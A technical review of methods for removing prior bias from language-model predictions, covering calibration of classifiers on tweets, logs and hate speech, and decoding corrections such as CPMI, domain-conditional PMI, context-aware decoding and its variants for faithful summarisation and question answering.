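Using words from the collection raised the average by ten points, while using "N/A" barely improved it. Most of the gain came from datasets with a large bias. GPT-3's average on 12 of the datasets rose from 56.7 to 64.3, but its score on one entailment dataset fell from 53.7 to 51.1.

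Division helped less when the prompt included clear instructions. On three sets of tweets, it raised the score of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 from 58.5 to 71.9 when the prompt contained only examples. When the prompt also explained what counted as hateful, ironic or offensive, division raised the score from 64.1 to 68.1.

Another way to avoid the bias is to replace "hate" and "neutral" with labels unrelated to the topic, such as "X" and "Y". This removed the effect of the vocabulary and improved GPT-J's uncorrected score. But once Fei and colleagues applied their correction, the original labels did best, because a label's meaning also gives the model information about the task.

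### When the correction changes a label

Suppose GPT-J reads a tweet and gives "hate" a probability of 0.90 and "neutral" 0.10. Dividing by the prior from the random words gives

"hate": 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95

"neutral": 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0

The label changes to "neutral". Compared with random words from the same collection, this tweet made "hate" slightly less probable and "neutral" twice as probable. Rescaling these two ratios to add up to 1 gives "hate" a probability of 0.32. A tweet needs an original "hate" probability above 0.95 to keep that label.

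This answer assumes that the two classes are equally common. Division removes the model's prior and puts nothing in its place, which amounts to using equal priors. If π is the true frequency of each class, Bayes' theorem requires another factor:

corrected score = p(label | text) × π(label) / q(label)

If the tweets come from a queue of user complaints and 80% of them really are hateful, the scores are 0.76 for "hate" and 0.40 for "neutral", and the original label was right. The two scores are equal when 68% of the tweets are hateful. If only 20% are hateful, the scores are 0.19 and 1.6, which favor "neutral" much more strongly than simple division does.

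Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, accept this limitation in a system that reads label probabilities from open models. They estimate the prior by averaging the predictions for texts the system has already processed, a method called batch calibration. They raise the prior to the power 0.75 before dividing by it, to remove only part of it, and warn that the correction lowers accuracy when the class frequencies are extreme. In the example above, a power of 0.75 would leave the tweet nearly undecided, with 50.3% for "neutral". A person should decide the label when it depends this much on the strength of the correction.

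Class frequencies can also change after deployment. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, study a way to track these changes without labels. The method takes the model's average prediction on earlier texts as q. To estimate π from the new texts, it starts with π equal to q, applies the formula above to each new text, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new π, and repeats until π stops changing.

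They tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. They measured its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy. When they changed the class frequencies, the method reduced the error by 2.7 percentage points on financial statements and 1.8 on hate speech. Without this change, the errors were 9.5 and 27.9 points, so the method left most of the error uncorrected. Adjusting the probabilities with labelled texts reduced the error much more.

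### Whether current models still need correcting

The models that Holtzman, Fei and their colleagues tested are several generations old, and newer ones generally need less correction. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models on questions whose correct answers were evenly distributed. Larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction subtracts each answer's average log-probability over 100 questions, chosen so that each answer is correct equally often. On a set of reading questions, it raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, but the instruction-tuned version improved only from 86.6% to 88.7%.

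A correction can also lower scores when there is little bias to remove. On four-choice knowledge questions, calibration with content-free fillers such as "N/A" lowered the basic version's score by 9.5 to 14.0 points and the tuned version's by 0.3 to 1.7. A tester can't reliably reuse an old estimate either. Correction terms from another model or prompt format kept at least 80% of their benefit in only about 10% of cases, and those from another dataset did so in 22%.

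Recent models still clearly favor some classes on certain topics. Iqbal and colleagues compared the models' average predictions, without training for the task, with the true class frequencies, using the same half-sum as the bias measure above. The difference was 0.17–0.38 for financial statements and 0.23–0.27 for hate speech, but at most 0.033 for requests to a virtual assistant. The last figure probably understates the bias, because the models only had to choose among closely related requests.

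Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, found something similar with computer logs. They asked models whether five-line extracts showed a fault, and exactly half of the extracts did. The table shows how often two models answered yes.

| Source of the logs | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| BGL (supercomputer) | 92% | 91% |
| Thunderbird (computer cluster) | 86% | 82% |
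| HDFS (file storage) | 11% | 39% |
| OpenStack (cloud service) | 18% | 16% |

The two models come from different companies but leaned the same way on every source, as we would expect if the vocabulary of the logs suggested an answer. However, these results come from single runs, and the evidence of a fault in the file-storage logs may lie outside the five lines. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes 52% of the time on average across the four sources, which looks nearly balanced. A tester has to check each source separately because the average hides these leanings.

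Patel and colleagues tried two corrections that need no labelled data on smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B. Before correction, 11 of 24 combinations of model, source and prompt gave the same answer to more than 85% of extracts. Calibration with a content-free filler reduced this to 10, and batch calibration raised it to 12. The increase is surprising because batch calibration subtracts the average prediction, which usually pushes answers towards an even split. However, a few extreme scores can distort an average.

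Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, give the most direct comparison of reference prompts. They tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, on balanced sets of texts, using many pairs of label words. Some pairs, such as "circle" and "square", were unrelated to the texts. In 45 of 86 combinations of model and labels, the model gave most texts the same label and was about as accurate as random guessing.

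| Reference | Combinations brought back towards balance, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Content-free fillers such as "N/A" | 16 |
| Random words from the collection | 16 |
| The same text without the labelled examples | 4 |
| Average over all the test texts | 45 |

The 45 in the last row overstates how well subtracting the average works, because the subtraction tends to produce an even split whether or not the labels are right. Accuracy, a more useful measure, recovered in 36 of the 45. In the other nine, the scores contained no information about the text after the subtraction, and for eight of them none of the other references helped either. Random words did no better than "N/A" here, unlike in Fei and colleagues' results, perhaps because the bias came mostly from the label words and examples rather than the topic.

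A single prior per label cannot correct a bias that depends on particular words in a text. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that four current models reached 95–97% balanced accuracy on a standard set of hate-speech tests. But changing only the group that a hateful sentence was about changed the verdict for 10.5% of sentence templates in Hy4, 6.2% in DeepSeek, 2.2% in GLM and 0.9% in MiniMax. If a model misses hate against one group, lowering the threshold for "hate" would catch more of it but would also flag more harmless posts about every other group.

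Models can also err in the other direction, by flagging harmless text. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective, a widely used hate-speech detector, correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, including sentences like "Gay people are awesome". In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku labelled a harmless meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". A prior averaged over the whole collection hides errors like these, so the word swaps described in the previous section are needed.

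A current model therefore needs to be tested on the actual texts and labels before anyone corrects it. If its probabilities are available and the classes are roughly balanced, averaging the probabilities over real texts is a better first way to estimate the prior than using "N/A" as the input. The gain from correction may be small. In AnyJev, removing part of the label prior added 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points to average accuracy on three tasks, after the system had corrected for the order of the options.

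### When a service gives no probabilities

Many services return only the chosen label. A tester can still detect a lean toward one label by labelling about 200 texts and comparing the share that the model labels "hate" with the true share. The tester should also count false alarms and misses separately, because they can cancel out and make the shares match even when some labels are wrong.

Researchers can also estimate a prior by asking the model repeatedly, though Bhatt and Ivanova warn that this may be less precise. Suppose 190 of 200 answers to random-word prompts are "hate". The estimate for "neutral" is then 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so the corrected score for "neutral" in the example above could be between 1.25 and 5. Each real text needs repeated answers too, which is a larger problem. If a model says "hate" nine times out of ten, the true probability could plausibly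 be from 0.56 to 0.997, and that range is too wide to tell whether it exceeds 0.95.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, produces rare labels more often. For one-token labels, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so the tester has to double the estimated log-odds afterwards. Reasoning models are harder to correct because their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write the label. The label's probability is then close to 1, and correcting for a fixed prior can't change the answer.

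For these services, changing the input is usually more practical than dividing by a prior. Patel and colleagues added the three most similar past cases, with their correct labels, to each prompt. On the supercomputer logs, the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled faulty fell from 92% to 57%, and its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.70 to 0.94. On the cloud logs, the share barely changed, from 18% to 17%, but the F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.34. The longer prompts raised the cost from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 cases.

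Instructions take less effort but are less dependable when the model is confident. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) examined 47,672 labels that models got wrong without guidance. The odds that a better prompt would correct an error fell by 16% for each standard deviation increase in the model's confidence in its original answer.

If labelled texts are available, a small trained classifier may be the better choice. Iqbal and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model than Jev, for each task. It overtook Jev on hate speech with only 100 to 250 labelled texts, but on requests to a virtual assistant it didn't clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set. A trained classifier also learns the class frequencies of its training texts, so it needs the same adjustment when the texts it classifies have different frequencies.

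## Subtracting the prior while a summary is being written

A summariser makes a new choice at every token, so there is no short list of answers whose probabilities a tester could divide by their priors just once. The correction therefore has to run during decoding, and each step it corrects needs two predictions, one made with the article and one made without it.

The first methods of this kind modify beam search. A beam search of width five keeps five partial summaries. At each step it extends each of them with every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's score to that summary's running total, and keeps the five extensions with the highest totals. The score is normally the token's log-probability. The correction changes that score without changing the trained model.

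### Correcting only when the model is uncertain

The simplest corrected score is the token's PMI. But many tokens are predictable without the article and still correct, such as grammatical words and the second half of a familiar name, and PMI penalises those too. When van der Poel and colleagues used PMI at every step, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, fell by 3.13%. Their own method, conditional PMI decoding (CPMI), subtracts the prior only where the summariser is uncertain, which cut the loss to 0.977%:

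score = log p(token | article, text so far) − λ × u × log p(token | text so far)

Here u is 1 if the entropy of the summariser's prediction is at least τ, which turns the correction on, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the size of the correction. If λ is 0, the method is ordinary beam search, and if λ is 1, it uses full PMI whenever the correction is on. Log-probabilities are negative, so subtracting one raises a token's score, most of all for tokens that are improbable without the article.

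For BART, τ was 3.5987, the entropy of an even choice among about 37 tokens, and λ was apparently 0.0656. (Van der Poel and colleagues print 0.656, but the axis of their search plot runs from 0.06 to 0.14, and Chae and colleagues, who reused the setting, give 0.0656.) The prior came from a separate language model trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, so the "general" probability that CPMI subtracts is already specific to BBC news.

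The threshold is based on an observation about 500 XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues had marked the unsupported parts. BART's entropy averaged 3.115 at the first token of an unsupported passage, equivalent to an even choice among 23 tokens, and 2.390 at supported tokens, equivalent to an even choice among 11. In a smaller summariser trained only on XSum, the averages were 4.197 and 3.689. BART's entropy fell to 2.449 on later tokens of an unsupported passage. The first words of a passage make the rest easy to predict, so the method has to act at the start.

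This evidence is limited because BART was only scoring the 500 summaries, which were the BBC's own. If a journalist's summary contains a fact that the article's text lacks, any model that has only the text should be uncertain at that point. The finding therefore shows that entropy rises where the article stops being informative, but not quite that BART hallucinates there. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) partly addresses this by examining responses that models had written themselves. Again, the first unsupported token had higher entropy than the later ones and was far easier to detect.

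A threshold also misses confident errors. *HACK* (2025) found that 9–43% of hallucinations in cases where the model could have given the right answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. BART's average entropy at a first unsupported token is 3.115, which is below the threshold of 3.5987, so CPMI would do nothing at a token with that entropy.

Unsurprisingly, then, CPMI barely changed BART's results. ROUGE-L stayed at 0.372, and one automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.126 to 0.128 while another fell. On the 500 marked summaries, CPMI moved the first unsupported tokens down BART's ranking by an average of 552 places, but also moved supported tokens down by an average of 275. With standard errors of 134 and 114, the difference could be due to chance.

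Penalising generic words produces more specific ones, but a weak summariser may get the specifics wrong. In one article, a driver who admitted drinking had hit and killed a police community support officer on a motorbike. BART's ordinary summary began "A man has been jailed"; with CPMI it began "A drink-driver has been jailed", which is closer to the story. The smaller summariser had written that a driver was jailed for the death of "a man", but with CPMI it wrongly wrote that a car had "killed a couple".

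### Summaries that follow a template

CPMI's prior doesn't depend on the article's topic. King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, give reasons to think it should. They read 43 XSum summaries of articles about football transfers. All 43 gave the player's full name, 88% gave the player's position and 78% gave the length of the contract, often without support in the article. A model trained on such summaries learns which details a transfer summary usually includes. For an article about the striker Brian Graham joining Cheltenham Town permanently, BART wrote that the club had signed "midfielder Scott Graham on loan". The article gave neither Graham's first name nor his position, but it said he had signed a two-year contract.

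According to King and colleagues, BART guesses the position because, under certain assumptions, the most probable summary includes a detail whenever the best guess at it is more probable than omitting it. Only 12% of transfer summaries omit the position. If BART gives "midfielder" a probability of 35% (an invented figure) and omission 12%, it writes "midfielder", although by those probabilities the word is more likely to be wrong than right. Common positions were indeed even more common in BART's summaries than in the training summaries.

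They also ran a small test that resembles removing the source. They wrote a sparse, three-sentence report of a fatal fire and made nine versions by combining three invented places with three types of building. All nine of BART's summaries got the location wrong. Eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital, and three attributed details to the police or fire service. These additions are typical of news about fires, but none were in the reports.

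The templates come at least partly from faulty training data. In 20 XSum summaries that King and colleagues checked by hand, 17.78% of the words were not supported by their source articles. In CNN/Daily Mail, a collection whose summaries stay closer to the articles, the figure was 1.57%. A model trained on XSum learns to add unsupported details, so results from XSum may exaggerate how much a summariser with better training data relies on topic templates.

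Their own remedy, Pinocchio, checks each token instead of estimating a prior. It accepts a token only if it passes at least one of eight checks, for example that the model is confident, that the word occurs in the part of the article the model is attending to, or that the word is very common. If no candidate passes, the search goes back a step, and after too many such steps it writes no summary. Human raters found 42.2% of Pinocchio's XSum summaries fully supported, against 28.7% of BART's. However, Pinocchio wrote summaries for only 211 of the 282 articles. The number of fully supported summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, so most of the improvement in the percentage came from withholding summaries.

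### Subtracting what the topic predicts

Chae and colleagues kept CPMI's threshold and strength but replaced its prior with a domain prior, adapting the domain-conditional PMI that Holtzman and colleagues had used for multiple-choice questions:

score = log p(token | article, keywords, text so far) − λ × u × log p(token | keywords, text so far)

The procedure for one article is as follows.

1. A program called KeyBERT picks the three words from the article that are closest in meaning to the article as a whole.
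2. Both models receive these keywords with the phrase "that is to say". The summariser also receives the article.
3. At each step, the summariser computes the probability of every token and the entropy of the prediction.
4. If the entropy is at or below the threshold, beam search uses the ordinary log-probability.
5. If it is above the threshold, the second model computes each token's probability from the keywords and the text so far, and the search subtracts λ times its logarithm.
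6. The search keeps the best partial summaries and returns to step 3.

The second model is a small GPT-2-type model trained on XSum. It has 45 million parameters to BART's 406 million, so the extra prediction takes less computation. Chae and colleagues also argue that BART would estimate the prior badly, because it hardly ever had to write without an article during training. The two models must share a vocabulary, so the researchers trained another small model to go with PEGASUS, the second summariser they tested.

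The bias to be removed is in BART, but the estimate of it comes from a separate model a ninth of BART's size. If BART assigns a higher probability to a warning in economic news than the small model does, the subtraction is too small, and if it assigns a lower one, the subtraction is too large.

### The "warning" example in numbers

Invented probabilities for the Scottish article show why the topic matters. Suppose the summariser is choosing between "warning" and "successful".

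| | "warning" | "successful" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the article | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability with the topic alone | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Probability with neither | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With the article ÷ with neither | 30 | 20 |
| With the article ÷ with the topic alone | 0.75 | 10 |

Plain probability ranks "warning" (0.30) above "successful" (0.20). Ordinary PMI gives the same order, since both words are equally rare in general text and their probabilities are therefore divided by the same number. Dividing by the domain prior puts "successful" first, because the article made it ten times as probable as the topic alone had, while making "warning" slightly less probable.

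This calculation uses full strength, λ = 1. At the strength that Chae and colleagues actually used, the scores are

"warning": log 0.30 − 0.0656 × log 0.40 = −1.14

"successful": log 0.20 − 0.0656 × log 0.02 = −1.35

and "warning" still wins. The order changes only when λ exceeds log(0.30/0.20) / log(0.40/0.02), which is about 0.135, or twice the strength used. At 0.0656, the correction can only settle close contests.

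The entropy threshold of 3.5987 is a further obstacle. In this example, the two words account for half the probability, so the other half would have to be spread over at least 170 or so tokens for the entropy to exceed the threshold. If a strong domain prior concentrates the probability on a few typical words, entropy falls and the correction stays off. The method is therefore best suited to cases where the prior sways an uncertain prediction, and it can miss cases where the prior has made the model confidently wrong.

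The two real summaries also diverge before either reaches "warning" or "successful". One continues "has issued a warning" and the other "has said it expects", so they first differ at "issued" and "said". After "has issued a", the word "warning" would be probable in almost any news story. Beam search can still correct the choice of "issued", because it compares whole partial summaries. A lower score for "warning" reduces the total score of the version with "issued", so the version with "said" can overtake it if the search has kept that version.

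### Results on BBC articles

Chae and colleagues tested the method on 11,333 XSum articles. AlignScore automatically measures how well the article supports the summary, and a higher score means better support. The table gives the results for BART.

| Prior subtracted | When | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search) | Never | 60.02 | 35.90 |
| General | Every token | 60.06 | 35.88 |
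| General (CPMI) | High entropy | 60.09 | 35.90 |
| From three keywords | Every token | 60.57 | 35.76 |
| From three keywords | High entropy | 60.78 | 35.81 |
| From random words | High entropy | 60.47 | 35.82 |
| From a random sentence | High entropy | 60.57 | 35.83 |
| From the first sentence | High entropy | 61.45 | 35.52 |

The keyword method beat CPMI by 0.69 points and beam search by 0.76. The advantage over CPMI is statistically significant, but with 11,333 articles even a very small difference can be significant. For PEGASUS, AlignScore rose from 59.28 with beam search to 59.40 with the keyword method. Chae and colleagues call the improvements relatively modest.

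Conditioning the prior on keywords helped more than the entropy threshold did. Replacing the general prior with the keyword prior added 0.51 points when the correction was applied to every token, and switching the correction off at low entropy added another 0.21.

Part of the 0.76 may reflect the choice of phrase. Chae and colleagues tried 18 introductory phrases and the keywords alone, and "that is to say" scored highest. Its scores there are identical to those in the main results, so the comparison apparently used the same articles. The average over all 19 variants is 60.56, a gain of 0.54 over beam search. Every variant still beat CPMI, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

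The result for random words is harder to explain by domain priors. Random words improved on beam search by 0.45 points, well over half the gain from keywords. Chae and colleagues define the domain prompt as a subset of the article's tokens, so the random words probably came from the article and carried some of its topic. Even so, only the remaining 0.31 points of the keywords' gain can be credited to choosing words that represent the topic well.

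The first sentence gave the highest AlignScore and the lowest ROUGE-L. It contains particular facts as well as the topic, so subtracting a prior based on it should penalise some of the details that the summary needs. The high AlignScore therefore suggests that something other than the subtraction helped, probably the summariser's own prompt, which also contains the extra words. When the article's first sentence appears twice in its input, the summariser may stay closer to that sentence.

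The comparison with beam search changes two things at once, because the summariser gets keywords in its prompt and the search also subtracts a prior. Giving the summariser the keywords without subtracting a prior would show how much the keywords contribute on their own. Keeping the summariser's prompt the same but subtracting a prior based on keywords from an unrelated article would show whether the prior needs to match the article's topic.

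### The errors that remained

Chae and colleagues then examined 500 summaries written with their method. They treated an AlignScore of 0.5 or lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a possible error, and two of the researchers classified each of those cases.

| Finding | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error, and the keywords did not reflect the topic | 120 | 24.0% |
| Suitable keywords, but a wrong number, name or statistic | 57 | 11.4% |
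| Suitable keywords, but another kind of error | 55 | 11.0% |
| No error | 268 | 53.6% |

The keywords thus failed to capture the topic in just over half of the 232 errors. In one article, the manager of the Scottish football club Falkirk talked about wanting a better striker than his young player Botti Bia-Bi. KeyBERT returned "bia", "falkirk" and "bi". These keywords don't show that the article is about transfers, so a small language model given them is unlikely to assign a high probability to "January", the month of a transfer window. The summary mentioned "the January transfer window", which wasn't in the article.

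With numbers, subtracting the prior could replace one invented figure with another. For an article about a Saudi prince's investment in Twitter, beam search gave the price as $3bn and the corrected version gave it as $2bn, with no support for either figure. Once the summariser has begun a sentence that needs a price, it has to produce some number, and lowering the score of one invented number only makes another more likely. To prevent the error, it would have had to avoid mentioning a price.

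In a third example, the correction made the summary worse. The keywords for an article about a paralysed rider who was training for a marathon included her first name, Claire. Beam search had added a surname, Gwynne, that the article did not support. Penalising "Claire" removed the surname but also the first name, and the new summary claimed that she hoped to become "the first person in the world to walk unaided". A summary often needs the keywords, but their presence in the prompt makes them more probable under the prior, so the correction penalises them.

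Better keywords might not have prevented all the errors in that 24%. Chae and colleagues did not report how often the keywords missed the topic in the 268 summaries without errors. If that was also about half the time, poor keywords made no difference. They also did not do the same count for beam search, so we can't tell from the table which kinds of error the method reduced. Since they looked only at summaries with low AlignScores, any errors that AlignScore missed are in the "no error" row.

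These results support a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. XSum summarisers do fall back on what is typical of a topic, and the invented fire reports are more direct evidence of this than any of the scores. Subtracting an estimate of the domain prior makes their summaries slightly more faithful by AlignScore, but this doesn't establish that domain priors caused the errors, because random words produced much of the improvement. A closer test would count unsupported words that are typical of each topic, such as "January" in transfer stories, and check whether the correction removes those words specifically.

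### Larger language models

BART and PEGASUS are small summarisers from 2019 and 2020. The procedure is simpler with a general language model, because running the same model a second time without the article gives the prior. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, combines the two runs in the same way as VCD does for images, and a larger α again means a stronger correction.

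Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, tested CAD with α = 0.5 and a more elaborate method of their own. SARA adds a third run in which the model receives only about ten key sentences, chosen by a separate program. Its score is

(1 + a) × [b × score with the article + c × score with the key sentences] − a × score without the article

where b and c add up to 1. A small added network sets a, b and c afresh for every token, so the strength of the correction is no longer fixed and there is no entropy threshold. The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for summaries that score well on ROUGE and on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. The language model itself doesn't change.

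The table gives FactKB scores on CNN/Daily Mail.

| Model | Plain decoding | CAD | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | 70.49 | 83.60 | 85.17 |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 85.59 | 89.90 | 90.74 |
| Mistral Instruct (7 billion) | 90.36 | 92.26 | 92.38 |
| Llama 2 Chat (7 billion) | 91.34 | 93.14 | 93.95 |

Most of SARA's improvement over plain decoding came from the subtraction. When Liu and colleagues removed the run without the article from SARA, GPT-Neo's score fell to 70.60, almost exactly its score with plain decoding. SARA's gains over CAD were between 0.12 and 1.57 points, on a measure that its network had been trained to raise. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, SARA scored slightly below CAD with Mistral (77.14 against 77.96). A more independent measure is GPT-4's ranking of the faithfulness of GPT-Neo's summaries under the three methods. GPT-4 ranked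 SARA first in 53–60% of cases on the three collections, and CAD first in 31–36%.

On CNN/Daily Mail, CAD raised GPT-Neo's score by 13 points, but it added only about 2 for Mistral and Llama 2, which are tuned to follow instructions. Mistral still gained 8 points on WikiHow. These models are now several generations old. A model that already keeps to the article has less to gain from CAD, so a current one may not gain even 2 points.

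These experiments also provide little evidence about domain priors. In the run without the article, the model receives only an instruction such as "Summary of the above news article:", so its predictions reflect what news summaries are like in general. The topic affects these predictions only through the words already in the summary. In the "warning" example, this prior is closer to the row for "neither" than to the row for the topic alone, at least at the start of the summary. If keywords were added to the run without the article, CAD would correct for the topic.

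CAD also changes the probabilities where there is no prior to remove. If the model without the article has no preference between two tokens, CAD with α = 0.5 raises their probabilities to the power 1.5, so a choice of 60% to 40% becomes 65% to 35%. Liu and colleagues sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (after discarding the least likely ones), so CAD made their sampling less random, which could improve a summary by itself. Plain decoding at a lower temperature, or greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would show how much of the gain this explains.

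An earlier paper on models that describe images, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), raises a similar doubt. It concludes that the gains reported on standard benchmarks came from a change in decoding behaviour and are not evidence of less hallucination. It recommends comparing any such method with greedy decoding and with a control that has the form of a correction but no meaningful content. The random words in Chae and colleagues' experiment are roughly such a control, and they reproduced much of the gain.

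The extra runs also take time. On three of the models, CAD took 23–25% longer than plain decoding and SARA took 59–67% longer. All these methods need the probability of every candidate token at every step, so they suit models the user runs directly rather than services that return only text.

### Starting from the source instead of the prior

Other decoding methods look for support in the article instead of estimating a prior. *BLooP* (2026) raises the probability of any token that would complete a word pair found in the article. The Scottish article contains "a successful", so after writing "a", the model would become more likely to write "successful", regardless of its prior about economic news. The method needs no second model or training, and it has only one setting. But it favors copying, so it doesn't help with correct paraphrases, and a word pair from the article can still end up in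 a false sentence.

*PrefixNLI* (2025) instead uses a second model while the summary is being written. For each candidate next token, this model judges whether the article supports the summary so far with that token added. This addresses meaning more directly than word pairs do, but it depends on how well the second model judges incomplete sentences.

A system can also use the contrast between runs to find errors without changing the wording. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) flags suspect tokens in answers based on retrieved documents. Like PMI, it is based on the idea that the source should influence supported tokens more than unsupported ones. As with image gain, a supported token can score low if the preceding words make it predictable, like "Commerce" after "Scottish Chambers of". CORTEX therefore also tracks how information from the documents passes through the earlier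 tokens. The decoding methods above do not, so they penalise "Commerce" whenever the correction is on.

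## Choosing how strongly to correct

A correction that rescues unusual answers can also break ordinary ones. The risk is easiest to see in context-aware decoding (CAD), the method that runs a model a second time without its source, because a single number sets its strength. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, score each token as

score = log p(token | full prompt) + α × [log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | reference prompt)]

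Here α is the strength, and at α = 0 the model decodes as usual.

Most research on how strongly to correct tests models with questions about a passage, because the answers are easy to check. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the prompt stated that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answered that it had won two. Researchers test for such errors with counterfactual passages, edited to contradict what the model memorised. The NQ-Swap benchmark, for example, replaces the answer in a Wikipedia passage with another name of the same type. Ordinary passages agree with what the model memorised, so they show how much the correction harms answers that didn't need it.

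### One strength, two outcomes

Suppose the competing answers to two questions have the following probabilities, and α is 1.

| | With the passage | Without it | CAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual passage: the passage's answer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| Counterfactual passage: the memorised answer | 0.50 | 0.80 | −1.16 |
| Ordinary passage: the correct answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Ordinary passage: a rare wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

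CAD corrects the model's answer on the counterfactual passage but makes its answer on the ordinary passage wrong. As in Bayes' theorem, the model's prediction is its prior multiplied by the evidence from the passage, which is a token's probability with the passage divided by its probability without it. CAD raises the evidence to the power 1 + α and leaves the prior unchanged, so at α = 1 it counts the evidence twice. On the counterfactual passage, the prior favours the memorised answer by 16 to 1 and the evidence favours the passage's answer by 12.8 to 1. Counting the evidence twice raises this to 164 to 1, so the passage's answer wins. On the ordinary passage, the prior favours the correct answer by 70 to 1. The passage made the rare answer ten times as probable but did not change the probability of the correct one, because the model already expected it. Counting this evidence twice favours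 the rare answer by 100 to 1, which outweighs the prior, so the rare answer wins.

A strength of 1 is therefore right for a model that gives the passage half the weight it should, and too high for a model that already weighs the passage correctly. In this example, any strength between 0.09 and 0.85 puts the right answer first both times, but the range differs from question to question. Even a strength within the range can do some harm if the model samples its answers. At α = 0.5, the rare answer's share of the two ordinary answers' combined probability rises from 13% to 31%.

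In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B who plays Zoey in *I Love You, Man*, and gave it a passage that contained "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Without CAD, the model correctly answered Rashida Jones, but with CAD it answered "Zooey Rice". They give the same explanation as above, that CAD rewards tokens that are improbable without the passage, so it doesn't reward an answer the model already knows.

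### What a fixed strength costs

In Shi and colleagues' own tests, CAD usually helped on both kinds of passage. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters went from 9.6% to 37.7% correct on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the unedited passages. A model that gets so few ordinary questions right is probably making poor use of the passage, so counting the evidence twice helps. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had trained on the same questions, started much higher. It rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the edited passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unedited ones.

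In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found a much larger loss. They had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions from memory, then wrote its answers into the passages so that passage and memory always agreed. CAD at α = 1 lowered accuracy on these passages from 88.2% to 64.0%, but raised it on NQ-Swap from 51.6% to 79.6%.

Some of that loss may come from the form of the answers. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that a strong correction made Llama 3 8B continue past the right answer and copy the rest of the sentence from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral 7B sometimes wrote rows of underscores. Exact-match scoring, which Wang and colleagues used, counts all of these as wrong. They are real failures, but a tester who sees only the score could mistake them for wrong facts.

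### Separating the passage from the instruction

When CAD removes the passage, it also has to remove the instruction to use it. Lee, Park and Lim measured the effects of the passage and the instruction separately in six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In one reference prompt, they replaced the passage with one from another question. In the other, they kept the passage but told the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. They measured how much each change lowered the log-probability of the tokens the model had written.

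Replacing the passage had, at the median, 22 times as much effect as reversing the instruction. When the passage agreed with the memorised answer instead of contradicting it, the median effect of the instruction fell by 59% and that of the passage by 31%. The larger fall for the instruction makes sense, because an instruction to ignore the passage changes little if the passage and the model's memory give the same answer.

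Their method, factorised contrastive decoding (FCD), therefore gives each change its own strength:

score = ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ_instruction) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ_passage)

Here ℓ is the log-probability under the full prompt, and the other two terms are the log-probabilities under the two reference prompts. The larger weight goes to the instruction, whose effect is small on ordinary passages.

FCD raised the average score on two counterfactual benchmarks by 7.2 points, and CAD raised it by 7.8. On three ordinary benchmarks, FCD gained 0.8 points and CAD lost 2.1. CAD made 7.1% of the previously correct answers there wrong, compared with 3.7% for FCD.

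The gain of 0.8 depends on one model. Mistral 7B gained 7.0 points on ordinary passages, largely because FCD shortened the full-sentence answers it tends to give, which raises a score based on word overlap. Four of the other five models lost between 0.2 and 1.7 points. Without Mistral, the average change is about −0.4 for FCD and −2.6 for CAD. Qwen3-32B, which Lee, Park and Lim tested separately, lost 2.2 points with FCD and 5.6 with CAD. FCD is clearly safer than CAD, but it still lowers most models' scores on ordinary passages.

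### Letting the predictions set the strength

Another approach is to choose a new strength at every token. Jiang and colleagues show that many such methods fit one formula:

p(token) ∝ p(token | reference prompt)^(1 − τ) × p(token | full prompt)^τ

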